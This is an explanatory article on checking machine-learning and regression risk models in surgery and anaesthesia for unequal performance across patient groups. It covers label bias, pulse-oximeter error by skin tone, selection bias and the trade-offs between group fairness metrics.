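# Fairness across patient groups as a condition for using machine learning in surgery and anaesthesia

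## What do prediction models do in surgery and anaesthesia, and what would a fairness requirement ask of them?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's risk from facts such as age, diagnoses and the planned operation. Surgeons and anaesthetists use these models throughout the perioperative period, which covers the time before, during and after an operation. More than 4 million people a year die within 30 days of surgery, according to *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* (2026), and many others survive with an infection, a kidney injury or a long stay in hospital. Surgeons used to judge these risks from their own experience and published complication rates, which rarely fitted the particular patient.

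Developers usually summarise a model's accuracy in one figure for all patients. A model can score well overall and still perform poorly in one group, for example by missing more complications in women than in men. Some researchers, regulators and hospitals therefore want to see a model's performance in each group before anyone relies on it. The checks needed depend on what the model does, which is easiest to see by following one patient.

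### From the clinic to the ward and home

Suppose a 72-year-old woman with diabetes has a tumour in her colon, and her surgeon proposes removing part of the bowel. Before they decide, the surgeon can use the ACS-NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator, a web page that the American College of Surgeons built from its national registry of operations and complications (the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program). The surgeon enters 20 facts about her and the code for the operation. According to the College's *About the ACS Risk Calculator*, the page gives estimates for up to 19 outcomes within 30 days, including death, infection, readmission and discharge to a nursing home.

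Those numbers change what she hears before she consents, and they can change whether she has the operation. Ahmed (2026) explains in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* that if the model underestimates risk for patients like her, she agrees to surgery believing it is safer than it is, and if it overestimates risk, she may turn down an operation that would have helped. Surgeons also use the figures to persuade. In interviews for *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* (2025), one emergency surgeon said a calculator is useful "if you want to stack the deck against surgery".

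The surgeon can also raise the estimate. According to the American College of Surgeons' *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions*, a button increases every predicted risk by one or two standard deviations, for patients with risk factors that the form does not capture. *Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Bilimoria, Liu and colleagues, 2013) describes the original version, in which one click raised the average predicted risk of death for one common colon operation from 1.2% to 9.6%, and two clicks raised it to 17.9%. A fairness check of the formula alone would not cover the surgeon's judgement about when to raise the estimate.

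Other models run without anyone typing in data, such as one at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that reads the records of everyone on the surgical schedule and flags those at high risk. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that clinicians at 20 of its hospitals were using the flags to coordinate care and to choose patients for prehabilitation (exercise, nutrition and similar preparation before surgery). A patient whom the model fails to flag may never hear of the programme. If our patient needed a new heart valve instead, her team would probably consult EuroSCORE II or the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' score. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) describes how such estimates guide the choice between open surgery, a catheter procedure and medication.

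During surgery, the anaesthetist watches the patient's blood pressure, because her kidneys, heart and brain may get too little blood if the mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg for long. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a machine-learning product from Edwards Lifesciences, uses the shape of the arterial pressure wave to estimate how likely such a fall is in the next few minutes. The anaesthetist can then treat the patient while her pressure is still normal. *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology* (2025) cites early validation studies in which the index correctly classified more than 80% of cases where the pressure then fell and more than 80% of cases where it did not.

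It is unclear whether acting on the warning helps patients. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, randomised 917 patients in 28 hospitals. In one arm, an index above 80 prompted the team to look for the cause and give fluid or a drug that raises blood pressure. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of these patients and 7.0% of those given ordinary care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had no data on how closely teams followed the protocol, so they could not tell whether the warnings were unhelpful or teams had failed to act on them. False alarms can also do harm. In *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring* (2025), a retrospective study of aortic surgery, patients managed with the index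 had more episodes of high blood pressure, which the researchers link to overtreatment.

Shukla, Fodor and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Critical Postoperative Interventions*, trained models to predict which patients will need a ventilator or other organ support after an operation. Such a prediction could affect whether a patient gets an intensive-care bed. The Apfel score, a simpler tool in routine use, sorts patients by their risk of nausea and vomiting based on a few facts, and clinicians use the result to help decide who gets preventive drugs. Researchers have also built models of postoperative pain to plan pain relief, though *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* (2026) reports that most of this work assesses only accuracy and that the models are never used on a ward.

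On the ward, early-warning systems monitor patients for sepsis and other deterioration, and an alert can lead to closer monitoring or bring a doctor to the bedside. Rohatgi and Mathur (2026) point out in *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* that a fast pulse and a high white-cell count are alarming in a medical patient but often normal two days after bowel surgery, so hospitals still need versions made for surgical patients. More than half of 30-day complications occur after discharge. Models that predict readmission, or that detect a wound infection in a photograph the patient sends in, could direct follow-up to those who need it, but both kinds remain largely experimental.

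### How much of this is in use, and does the type of model matter?

Few of the machine learning models are in routine use. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models tested prospectively, on patients or with clinicians, and not only on past data. Of 275 records, 19 studies qualified. Eleven concerned the Hypotension Prediction Index, and seven of those received funding from its manufacturer. The reviewers found two tools in wide use, the index and the ACS calculator, and few others used outside research. According to their table of reporting quality, only three of the 19 studies assessed bias.

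That count is a minimum, because a hospital can run a model without publishing a prospective study of it. The Pittsburgh system, for example, is not among the 19. But clinicians may have access to a model without being influenced by it. In the Perioperative ORACLE trial, with about 5,000 patients, clinicians who saw machine-learning predictions were no better at forecasting complications than clinicians who did not. Rohatgi and Mathur attribute this to anchoring, meaning that the clinicians stuck to their own first estimates.

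Many of the tools that clinicians consult are regressions. Logistic regressions, such as EuroSCORE II and the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' score, give each risk factor a weight, add up the weights and convert the sum into a probability. Gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, instead combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It therefore picks up interactions between risk factors that a regression includes only if its designer specifies them.

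The ACS calculator began as a set of regressions, which Bilimoria and colleagues built on 1.4 million operations. By 2023 its developers had moved it to gradient boosting on 5 million, as Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator*. The reviews by Mevik and colleagues and by Ahmed still class it as a regression. The College last updated its parameters in April 2026. Surgeons enter the same 20 facts as before, so they would hardly notice the change of method.

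The method used to build a model also doesn't determine whether it is fair. A regression and a boosted model trained on the same records are affected by the same gaps in them, and often differ only slightly in accuracy. Magouliotis and colleagues cite a comparison on more than 220,000 heart operations in which machine learning scored about 0.83 on a common measure of ranking accuracy and EuroSCORE II about 0.82. Ahmed argues that concern about unequal performance applies to both kinds of model. A hospital that audited only products sold as AI would leave out some of the scores its surgeons quote most often.

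### Reading a model's performance

The scale in that comparison is one of several measures that any check needs. A real example makes them concrete. MyRISK is a French score that draws on a digital questionnaire which patients fill in before surgery. Mevik and colleagues report its results in 389 patients: sensitivity 94%, specificity 49%, positive predictive value 7%. Together these imply that about 4% of patients had a complication. Scaled up to 1,000 patients and rounded to whole people, the results look roughly like this:

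| | Complication | No complication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as at risk | 38 | 490 | 528 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 470 | 472 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the complication whom the model flags, here 38 of 40. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag, here 470 of 960. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the complication, here 38 of 528, or about 7%. Whether the model is good depends on what happens after a flag. Making 490 unnecessary phone calls may be acceptable if only two patients are missed, but the hospital would run out of intensive-care beds if it reserved one for every flagged patient.

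Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, the share of a group in whom the event occurs. If complications doubled to 80 per 1,000 and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would rise from 7% to about 14%. Only about 16 of the 389 patients in the original sample (4%) had complications, so one more missed complication would have lowered the sensitivity by about six percentage points. Splitting those 16 by sex or ethnicity would leave very few patients from whom to estimate each group's sensitivity.

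All the figures in the table depend on the threshold the developers set for a flag, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c-statistic) does not. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the event above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. MyRISK scored 0.71. In 2013 the ACS calculator scored 0.944 for death, but this partly reflects the wide range of patients, because it is easy to rank a minor elective procedure below an emergency operation on the aorta. Cohen and colleagues note that the calculator's AUROC falls steadily as the test narrows from all surgery to bowel surgery to a single operation.

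Our patient also needs more than a ranking to give consent. She wants to know whether her risk is 2% or 10%, so the model must be well calibrated, meaning that predicted risks agree with the rates at which events occur. If the calculator gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, about ten of them should have the complication. If every prediction were halved, the AUROC would not change, because the patients would stay in the same order, but every patient would be told a risk half as high as it should be. Bilimoria and colleagues themselves thought the c-statistic a poor main measure for a tool whose purpose is to quote risks. Ranking is mostly enough, however, for choosing which five of tonight's patients get the five free beds.

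### What "bias" means, and what the requirement is

People can mean different things when they call a surgical model biased, and Ahmed distinguishes them. Statistical bias is systematic error in the estimates. For example, EuroSCORE II tends to overestimate the risk of today's low-risk heart patients because outcomes have improved since its developers gathered their data. Representational bias is a mismatch between the training data and the patients on whom clinicians will use the model. The ACS registry, for instance, has too few small and community hospitals. Social or discriminatory bias is an unjustified difference in a model's behaviour across protected groups.

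That last definition covers only "unjustified" differences. Any useful model predicts higher surgical risk for 85-year-olds than for 40-year-olds, and this is justified because more of them die. A difference is unjustified when, for instance, a model misses twice as many complications in one ethnic group as in another and no clinical purpose calls for it. Skewed data can cause such a gap, but a model whose data omit a group may still predict well for that group if the same risk factors operate there. Ahmed adds that a model can be well calibrated within every group and still benefit some groups more than others. Systematic reviews use "risk of bias" in a different sense, to mean flaws in how researchers designed or analysed a study. Rohatgi and Mathur cite a review that found a high risk of bias among 103 perioperative machine-learning tools, but that finding concerns the quality of the research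 and does not establish how the tools treat different groups.

Under the fairness requirement, clinicians can use a model on patients only after there is evidence of how it performs in each relevant group and someone responsible for those patients has decided whether that performance is acceptable for the intended use. Relevant groups are those that the model's errors could plausibly affect differently, commonly defined by sex, age and ethnicity. In practice, the hospital or developer fills in the table above for each group, checks calibration in each, and considers the consequences of a missed patient or a false alarm. Competing definitions of equal performance complicate the decision, and in the United States civil-rights law adds further duties. The figures need not be identical across groups, and the requirement applies equally to a three-variable score and a neural network. If a model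 misses 5% of complications in men and 15% in women, someone must know that before the model is used and be able to explain why the hospital should or should not go ahead.

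## How can an accurate model serve some patients worse, and why check before it is used?

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who have a complication after surgery, 100 belong to a minority group and 900 to the rest of the population. A model flags 50 of the 100 and 720 of the 900, so its sensitivity is 50% in the minority group and 80% in the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 77%. A hospital that saw only the overall figure could not tell that the model misses half the complications in the minority group and a fifth in everyone else.

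Overall sensitivity can improve while the minority does worse, because each group counts in proportion to its share of the complications. Suppose the majority has 90% of them. If a new version flags 84% of complications in the majority and only 30% in the minority, overall sensitivity rises to 78.6%, and a developer who looks only at the average will prefer it. A model that flagged 80% in the majority and none in the minority would still have an overall sensitivity of 72%.

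Gaps like this have several causes, which often occur together, and more data cures only some of them.

### Too few patients, or a harder problem

The usual explanation for a model serving one group worse is that the training data included too few patients from that group. Training adjusts the model to minimise its average error over all the training patients, so a group that makes up 5% of the records has little influence on the result. If the risk factors work differently in that group, the model mostly learns the majority's pattern.

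The shortage of small and community hospitals in the American College of Surgeons' registry matters because, according to Ahmed, minority and uninsured patients in the United States are much less likely to get their care at large academic centres. A model of risk in emergency bowel surgery that is trained on data from hospitals with intensive-care specialists on site all night may underestimate the risk at a small hospital that has to send its sickest patients elsewhere by ambulance. Developers often don't find out, because they test the model where they built it. Ahmed cites a review of 103 machine-learning studies in perioperative medicine, in which 75% of the studies relied on validation at a single centre and only 14 studies validated their model externally at several centres.

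But the link between a group's numbers and a model's performance is looser than this suggests. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, split the error that a model can be expected to make in a group into three parts:

expected squared error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias here means the distance between the model's typical prediction and the best possible prediction from the same inputs. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the developers had drawn a different sample of patients. Irreducible error is the error that remains even with unlimited data and an ideal model, because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. Adding patients from a group can reduce the bias and variance, but not the irreducible error.

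Chest X-rays show both effects. Petersen and colleagues discuss experiments in which Larrazabal and colleagues varied the mix of men and women in the training data. The models did better in whichever sex the data contained more of. Yet for a collapsed lung and for thickening of the lung's lining, even a model trained only on women did worse in women than in men. One likely reason is that breast tissue hides part of the chest in a frontal X-ray. The result was more surprising in Petersen's own team's work on brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, where replacing some of the men in the training data with women slightly improved the model's performance in both sexes.

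Prediction in surgery is also harder for some patient groups than for others. Abdominal ultrasound gives poorer images in obese patients, so a model that reads these images before an operation gets less information from them. Older patients have more coexisting illnesses, which can make their clinical course harder to predict. Predictions will also be less certain for a group whose outcomes depend more on something nobody records, such as a hormone level that fluctuates more in women. Thousands more records of the same kind would not close these gaps in accuracy, but a better scan or an extra blood test might.

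### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

A model can predict its outcome label equally well in every group and still be unfair if that label is a poor substitute for what clinicians care about.

American hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients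 had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race. Its manufacturer had trained it to predict the next year's health-care costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the next year's costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, costs were on average $1,801 a year lower for Black patients because they received less care, so an accurate forecast of their costs understated how ill they were. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialist visits, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

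To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team then trained three models, and the share varied less between them than in the simulation. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. All three models were reasonably good at finding patients with high costs or many active conditions, so a developer looking at the usual accuracy figures would have had little indication that the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

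The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million people and confirmed the problem. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

Ahmed points out that the same thing could happen to any surgical model whose label depends on access to care, such as readmission within 30 days. Whether a patient came back to hospital is only loosely related to whether she had a complication. A woman who develops a wound infection but lives three hours away, or fears the bill, may never return, and her operation is then recorded as a success. A model trained on such records will rate patients like her as low-risk, and the follow-up calls will go to other people. The model can also overestimate risk, when patients without a family doctor return to hospital for problems that a family doctor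 would have treated. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which its developers piloted on readmission models, therefore asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs.

No blood test measures pain after surgery, so a developer has to label it using the score a nurse wrote down or the dose of painkillers the patient received. Petersen and colleagues list racial bias in pain assessment among the known sources of wrong labels in medicine. If staff on a ward have under-treated one group's pain, a model trained on past doses will predict that the group needs little relief.

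Testing on more records from the same ward would not expose the mistake, because the model's predictions would match those records. Random errors in the labels can instead make a model look worse than it is in the group with the messiest records, which in standard chest X-ray collections is the oldest patients. Testing can therefore show a gap between groups that is only a result of label errors, or miss a real one.

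### Unequal measurement

A model's inputs can also be wrong for one group. The pulse oximeter, a clip that almost every patient wears during an anaesthetic, shines red and infrared light through the finger and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from how much of each the tissue absorbs. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, found that skin pigment weakens the change in red-light absorption that the calculation depends on. In people with darker skin, the device tends to read too high, and the overestimate grows as the true oxygen level falls.

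Occult hypoxaemia occurs when an arterial blood sample shows a saturation below 88% but the oximeter gives an acceptable reading. Doctors compared the two measurements in patients receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020. When the oximeter read 92 to 96%, arterial saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive-care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

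The gap also exists in the operating theatre. *Self-reported Race/Ethnicity and Intraoperative Occult Hypoxemia* (2022) compared 151,070 pairs of readings from 46,253 patients under anaesthesia. Occult hypoxaemia occurred in 2.1% of pairs from Black patients, 1.8% from Hispanic patients and 1.1% from White patients. The rates are lower here partly because the study included every oximeter reading from 92 to 100%, and true saturation is rarely below 88% when the oximeter reads 99%. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of occult hypoxaemia were 44% higher for Black patients and 31% higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients. The study found no such association for Asian patients.

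All these comparisons use race as a rough substitute for skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone directly with a spectrophotometer in 903 patients in English intensive-care units. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given people with covid-19 to use at home. At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

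The home scheme told people to seek help at a reading of 94% or below, and a difference of one point moves many readings across that threshold. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings still above 94% ranged, depending on the device, from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms became rarer as skin tone darkened. The international standard for oximeters relies on a measure of overall accuracy that combines systematic and random error. This measure had no consistent relation to skin tone, so it hid the gap, much as the 77% did in the example above.

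The team did not test hospital monitors, so these percentages do not apply to the operating theatre. The direction of the error is well supported, however. A 2024 systematic review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, included 18 retrospective clinical studies, 17 of which reported some inaccuracy related to ethnicity. A single blood test that matches the oximeter does not guarantee that a patient's later readings will be accurate. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* reports that on American veterans' wards, a recent match was a less reliable sign of accurate later readings in Black patients than in White patients.

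This error also affects any perioperative model that uses oxygen saturation as an input. If the ward oximeter reads 95% when a patient's true saturation is 91%, an early-warning score will rate her as safer than she is. A developer could make things worse by defining the outcome with the same device, for example as any oximeter reading below 90% in the recovery room. The missed episodes would also be missing from the test data, so a subgroup evaluation would not reveal the problem.

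It is less certain how much harm these hidden episodes of low oxygen cause. *Association of intraoperative occult hypoxemia* covered 25,234 surgical patients, of whom 351 had at least one such episode. Their odds of dying within 30 days were 2.89 times those of other patients. The link did not differ by race, so if the episodes cause deaths, Black patients would suffer more because they have more episodes. But very sick patients may be more likely both to have these episodes and to die, and a study of past records can only partly separate the effect of illness from that of low oxygen. A meta-analysis, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, judged the evidence on unequal clinical harm insufficient for firm conclusions. Testing oximeters by skin tone, which regulators have taken up, is justified even while the amount of harm remains uncertain.

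### Patients who never had the operation

A surgical registry contains only people who had surgery, but surgeons consult risk calculators before it is decided whether a patient will have an operation. The registry has no information on how patients who were never offered an operation would have fared.

This would matter less if all patients were equally likely to be offered surgery. Ahmed cites analyses of English records that found substantially lower rates of hip and knee replacement among Black and Asian patients. He also cites *Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 report by the US Institute of Medicine, which found that Black patients received fewer clinically necessary procedures than White patients, regardless of insurance or severity of illness.

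The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose surgeons offer knee replacements to patients from one group only when they are unusually fit. Few of those patients have complications, so the model underestimates the risk for patients of ordinary fitness from the same group. If the group instead tends to reach a surgeon late, with advanced disease, the model will overestimate the risk for those who come early. Adjusting for factors such as age and diabetes removes the error only as far as the registry form captures what the surgeon saw. Testing the model on the same registry doesn't help much, because the test patients were selected in the same way. A better test would follow everyone whom family doctors referred, including those who never had the operation, although no one can observe what surgery would have done for them.

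### Race without a race field

Whether a model should include race is disputed, but leaving it out does not remove it from the data. Ahmed reports that Gichoya and colleagues trained deep-learning models to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The models could identify race even from cropped or degraded images, and nobody has explained how.

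Models can also tell Black and White patients apart from just four vital signs, though less accurately. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) matched Black and White intensive-care patients on diagnosis, age, sex and severity of illness. They then trained models to distinguish the two groups by heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, all of which an anaesthetist also monitors. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.74.

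Much of the information came from the oximeter. With heart rate, breathing rate and the oximeter's readings, the same method scored 0.72. When the researchers replaced the oximeter's readings with oxygen saturation measured from an arterial line, it scored 0.60. Switching between cuff and arterial-line measurements of blood pressure made no such difference. The model was therefore probably detecting race partly through the oximeter's error.

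Other proxies reflect how often people see a doctor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon-cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Neither has anything to do with stroke, but both are more common in the records of people who use a lot of health care. A preoperative model that uses many diagnosis codes could go wrong in the same way, because it would count a patient with undiagnosed high blood pressure as not having it. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that models of intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks have performed worse in poorer populations, and sparse medical records may be one reason.

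A model may contain enough information to work out a patient's race without that affecting its predictions, so none of this proves that a particular surgical score treats patients differently by race. But a developer can't rule this out by pointing out that the model has no race field, because the cost-based algorithm had no race field either and still treated patients differently by race.

### Why check before anyone relies on the score

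Such faults are hard to detect once a model is in use, because when clinicians act on a score, their treatment changes the outcomes the hospital would use to judge that score.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women would each have a complication without treatment, and a model flags 80 of the men and 50 of the women. Staff respond promptly to the men's flags and prevent 60 of those 80 complications. They tend to dismiss the women's flags and prevent none. The records then show 40 men with a complication, 20 of whom the model had flagged, and 100 women, 50 of whom it had flagged. Measured sensitivity is therefore 50% in both sexes, even though the model missed 50 women and only 20 men, and the women received worse care. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it will learn to rate men like the 60 whose complications were prevented as low risk.

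Obermeyer and colleagues faced this problem because the hospital was already using the scores to allocate extra care. Before judging the scores against patients' health, they ran several analyses to rule out a large effect of the extra-care programme on that health. If the effect had been large, they could not easily have used those health measures.

Models should also be checked early because they repeat an error for every similar patient in every hospital that uses them, whereas a surgeon who misjudges one group affects only their own patients, and colleagues may judge differently. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of the kind that Obermeyer's team studied to about 200 million Americans a year. The fault in that algorithm came to light only because the researchers had unusual access to its data. Doctors reviewed the algorithm's recommendations but corrected little of the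 fault. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with the same scores.

An early check would have caught this fault only if it used the right outcome. The algorithm would have passed a check that compared predicted costs with actual costs. Comparing its predictions with the diagnoses and laboratory results also in the hospital's records would have revealed the problem before any patient lost a place.

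A serious argument against requiring checks before use is that some failures appear only in live use. Developers can't tell from past records whether nurses will respond to a flag as quickly for one patient as for another, or whether the live data feed will match the tidied files they worked with. Some groups are also too small to assess in advance. Even Velichkovska and colleagues, who looked for racial bias using a database of 200,859 admissions, left out Asian American and Native American patients because only 177 and 84, respectively, met the study's criteria. If every hospital waited until it had enough patients in each group, some useful models would never be used, and a group for which a model catches half of all complications might go without a warning that is better than none.

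A silent trial, in which the hospital runs the model on live patients without showing clinicians its output, partly solves this problem. It exposes faults in the data feed without changing treatment, but it cannot show how staff will respond to the flags, which has to be observed after launch. Martin and colleagues ask oximeter makers for robust testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Monitoring also needs the earlier results for comparison. In the example of the men and women, if both figures came out at 50% after launch, a hospital that had measured 80% and 50% beforehand would know that something was wrong, while one that had measured nothing would think the model was fair.

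## How is fairness between groups measured, and can every measure be met at once?

Suppose a model flags surgical patients at risk of a complication, and a hospital tests it on two groups of 1,000. In group A, 100 patients have the complication, and in group B, 200 do, so the base rates are 10% and 20%. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the patients who have the complication and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not.

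| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Complication, flagged (true positives, TP) | 80 | 160 |
| Complication, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 40 |
| No complication, flagged (false positives, FP) | 90 | 80 |
| No complication, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 810 | 720 |

The model makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, but its flags are correct for 80 of the 170 patients flagged in group A (47%) and 160 of the 240 flagged in group B (67%). Whether the model is fair depends on whether fairness requires equal error rates or an equal share of correct flags, and researchers have a name for each definition.

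### The criteria, and who loses when one fails

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of patients flagged | (TP + FP) / N | 17% | 24% |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | both of the above | 80%, 10% | 80%, 10% |
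| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 47% | 67% |

A failure of equal opportunity harms patients who are about to have the complication. If the model's sensitivity in group A were 50%, another 30 such patients in that group would get no warning. When predictive equality fails, the harm falls on patients who would have been fine. They get a drug they don't need or spend an extra night on a monitor, or a surgeon talks them out of an operation. Equalised odds combines the two criteria (*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, 2026), so it protects both kinds of patient.

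Predictive parity fails in the example. More than half of the flags in group A are false alarms, so more of the resulting treatment is wasted. Nurses may also learn to take those flags less seriously, which would harm the 80 patients who are flagged correctly.

Statistical parity fails too, but this harms no one, because group B really does have twice as many complications. To flag the same share of each group, the model would have to flag more healthy patients in group A or miss more sick ones in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this criterion well suited to hiring and college admissions but hard to justify for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. It is also hard to justify for predicting most clinical risks.

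Calibration within groups concerns the predicted risk itself, before anyone sets a threshold for a flag:

P(complication | predicted risk = s, group = g) = s, for every s and every g

Some researchers use a weaker version that requires only that a given score correspond to the same complication rate in every group. A model that reported twice the true risk for everyone could meet this requirement, but it would mislead every patient who was told their estimate.

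When calibration fails in one group, its members get the wrong care for their actual risk. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from diabetes screening, where a model that ignores race and ethnicity misjudges risk in some groups. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening test expected to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients would have one expected to do them more harm than good.

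A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If the threshold is 20%, and most flagged patients have a risk near 25% in one group and near 50% in the other, the positive predictive values will be about 25% and 50%, even though every predicted risk is accurate.

### The four-fifths ratio

Some studies of clinical models also report a "disparate impact" ratio, which comes from US employment law. Four federal agencies adopted the rule behind it in 1978 (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 1978). Agencies generally treat it as a sign of adverse impact if an employer's selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

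four-fifths ratio = selection rate in the group / highest selection rate in any group

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) explains that regulators with few resources use the rule to screen for discrimination, not to define it, and that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Even a significant gap does not settle a case, because the employer can still show that the practice is necessary for the business. Computer scientists built the four-fifths ratio into popular fairness software without the rest of this legal process. Their version often compares each group with the majority, while the rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate.

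The rule may be withdrawn. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The commission has since sent the White House a plan to rescind them, which is now under review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The ratio would fit clinical risk poorly even if the law were settled. Being hired is good for an applicant, but being flagged can be good for a patient (a monitored bed) or bad (a refused operation), and the result depends on whether one compares the shares flagged or the shares not flagged. In the example, the ratio of the shares flagged is 17/24, or 0.71, which fails, while the ratio of the shares not flagged is 76/83, or 0.92, which passes. Watkins and colleagues point out this flaw in general terms. It is worse for rare events. If a model flags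 10% of one group and 5% of another, the ratio for unflagged patients is 0.95, although the first group is flagged at twice the rate of the second.

The ratio also doesn't depend on which patients fall ill, so a model that flagged a random fifth of each group would score a perfect 1.0. Ahmed describes a study of readmission after colorectal cancer surgery that counted a model as fair if the ratio lay between 0.80 and 1.25. A model can pass this test and still miss more readmissions in one group than in another.

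### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Chouldechova responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct and were bound to occur together.

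The proof needs only the four counts. Let p be the base rate in a group of N patients, FNR the false-negative rate (one minus sensitivity), FPR the false-positive rate and PPV the positive predictive value. Then:

1. The number of true positives is TP = p · N · (1 − FNR).
2. The number of false positives is FP = (1 − p) · N · FPR.
3. Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), it follows that FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

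Putting the first two lines into the third and solving for the false-positive rate gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR)

The false alarm rate is 1/9 × 90/80 × 0.8 = 10% in group A and 1/4 × 80/160 × 0.8 = 10% in group B, matching the table. The first factor depends only on the base rate. If the base rate differs between two groups and the positive predictive value is the same, the false alarm rate and the miss rate cannot both be the same. The only exceptions are a model that never raises a false alarm and one that never catches a case.

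Suppose the hospital wants a flag to be as reliable in group A as in group B. It can raise the threshold for group A until, say, the model flags 60 of the 100 patients with the complication and 30 of the 900 without it. The positive predictive value is now 67% in both groups. But sensitivity in group A has fallen from 80% to 60%, so 40 patients with the complication get no warning, up from 20. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, equally reliable ratings made some gap in the error rates unavoidable.

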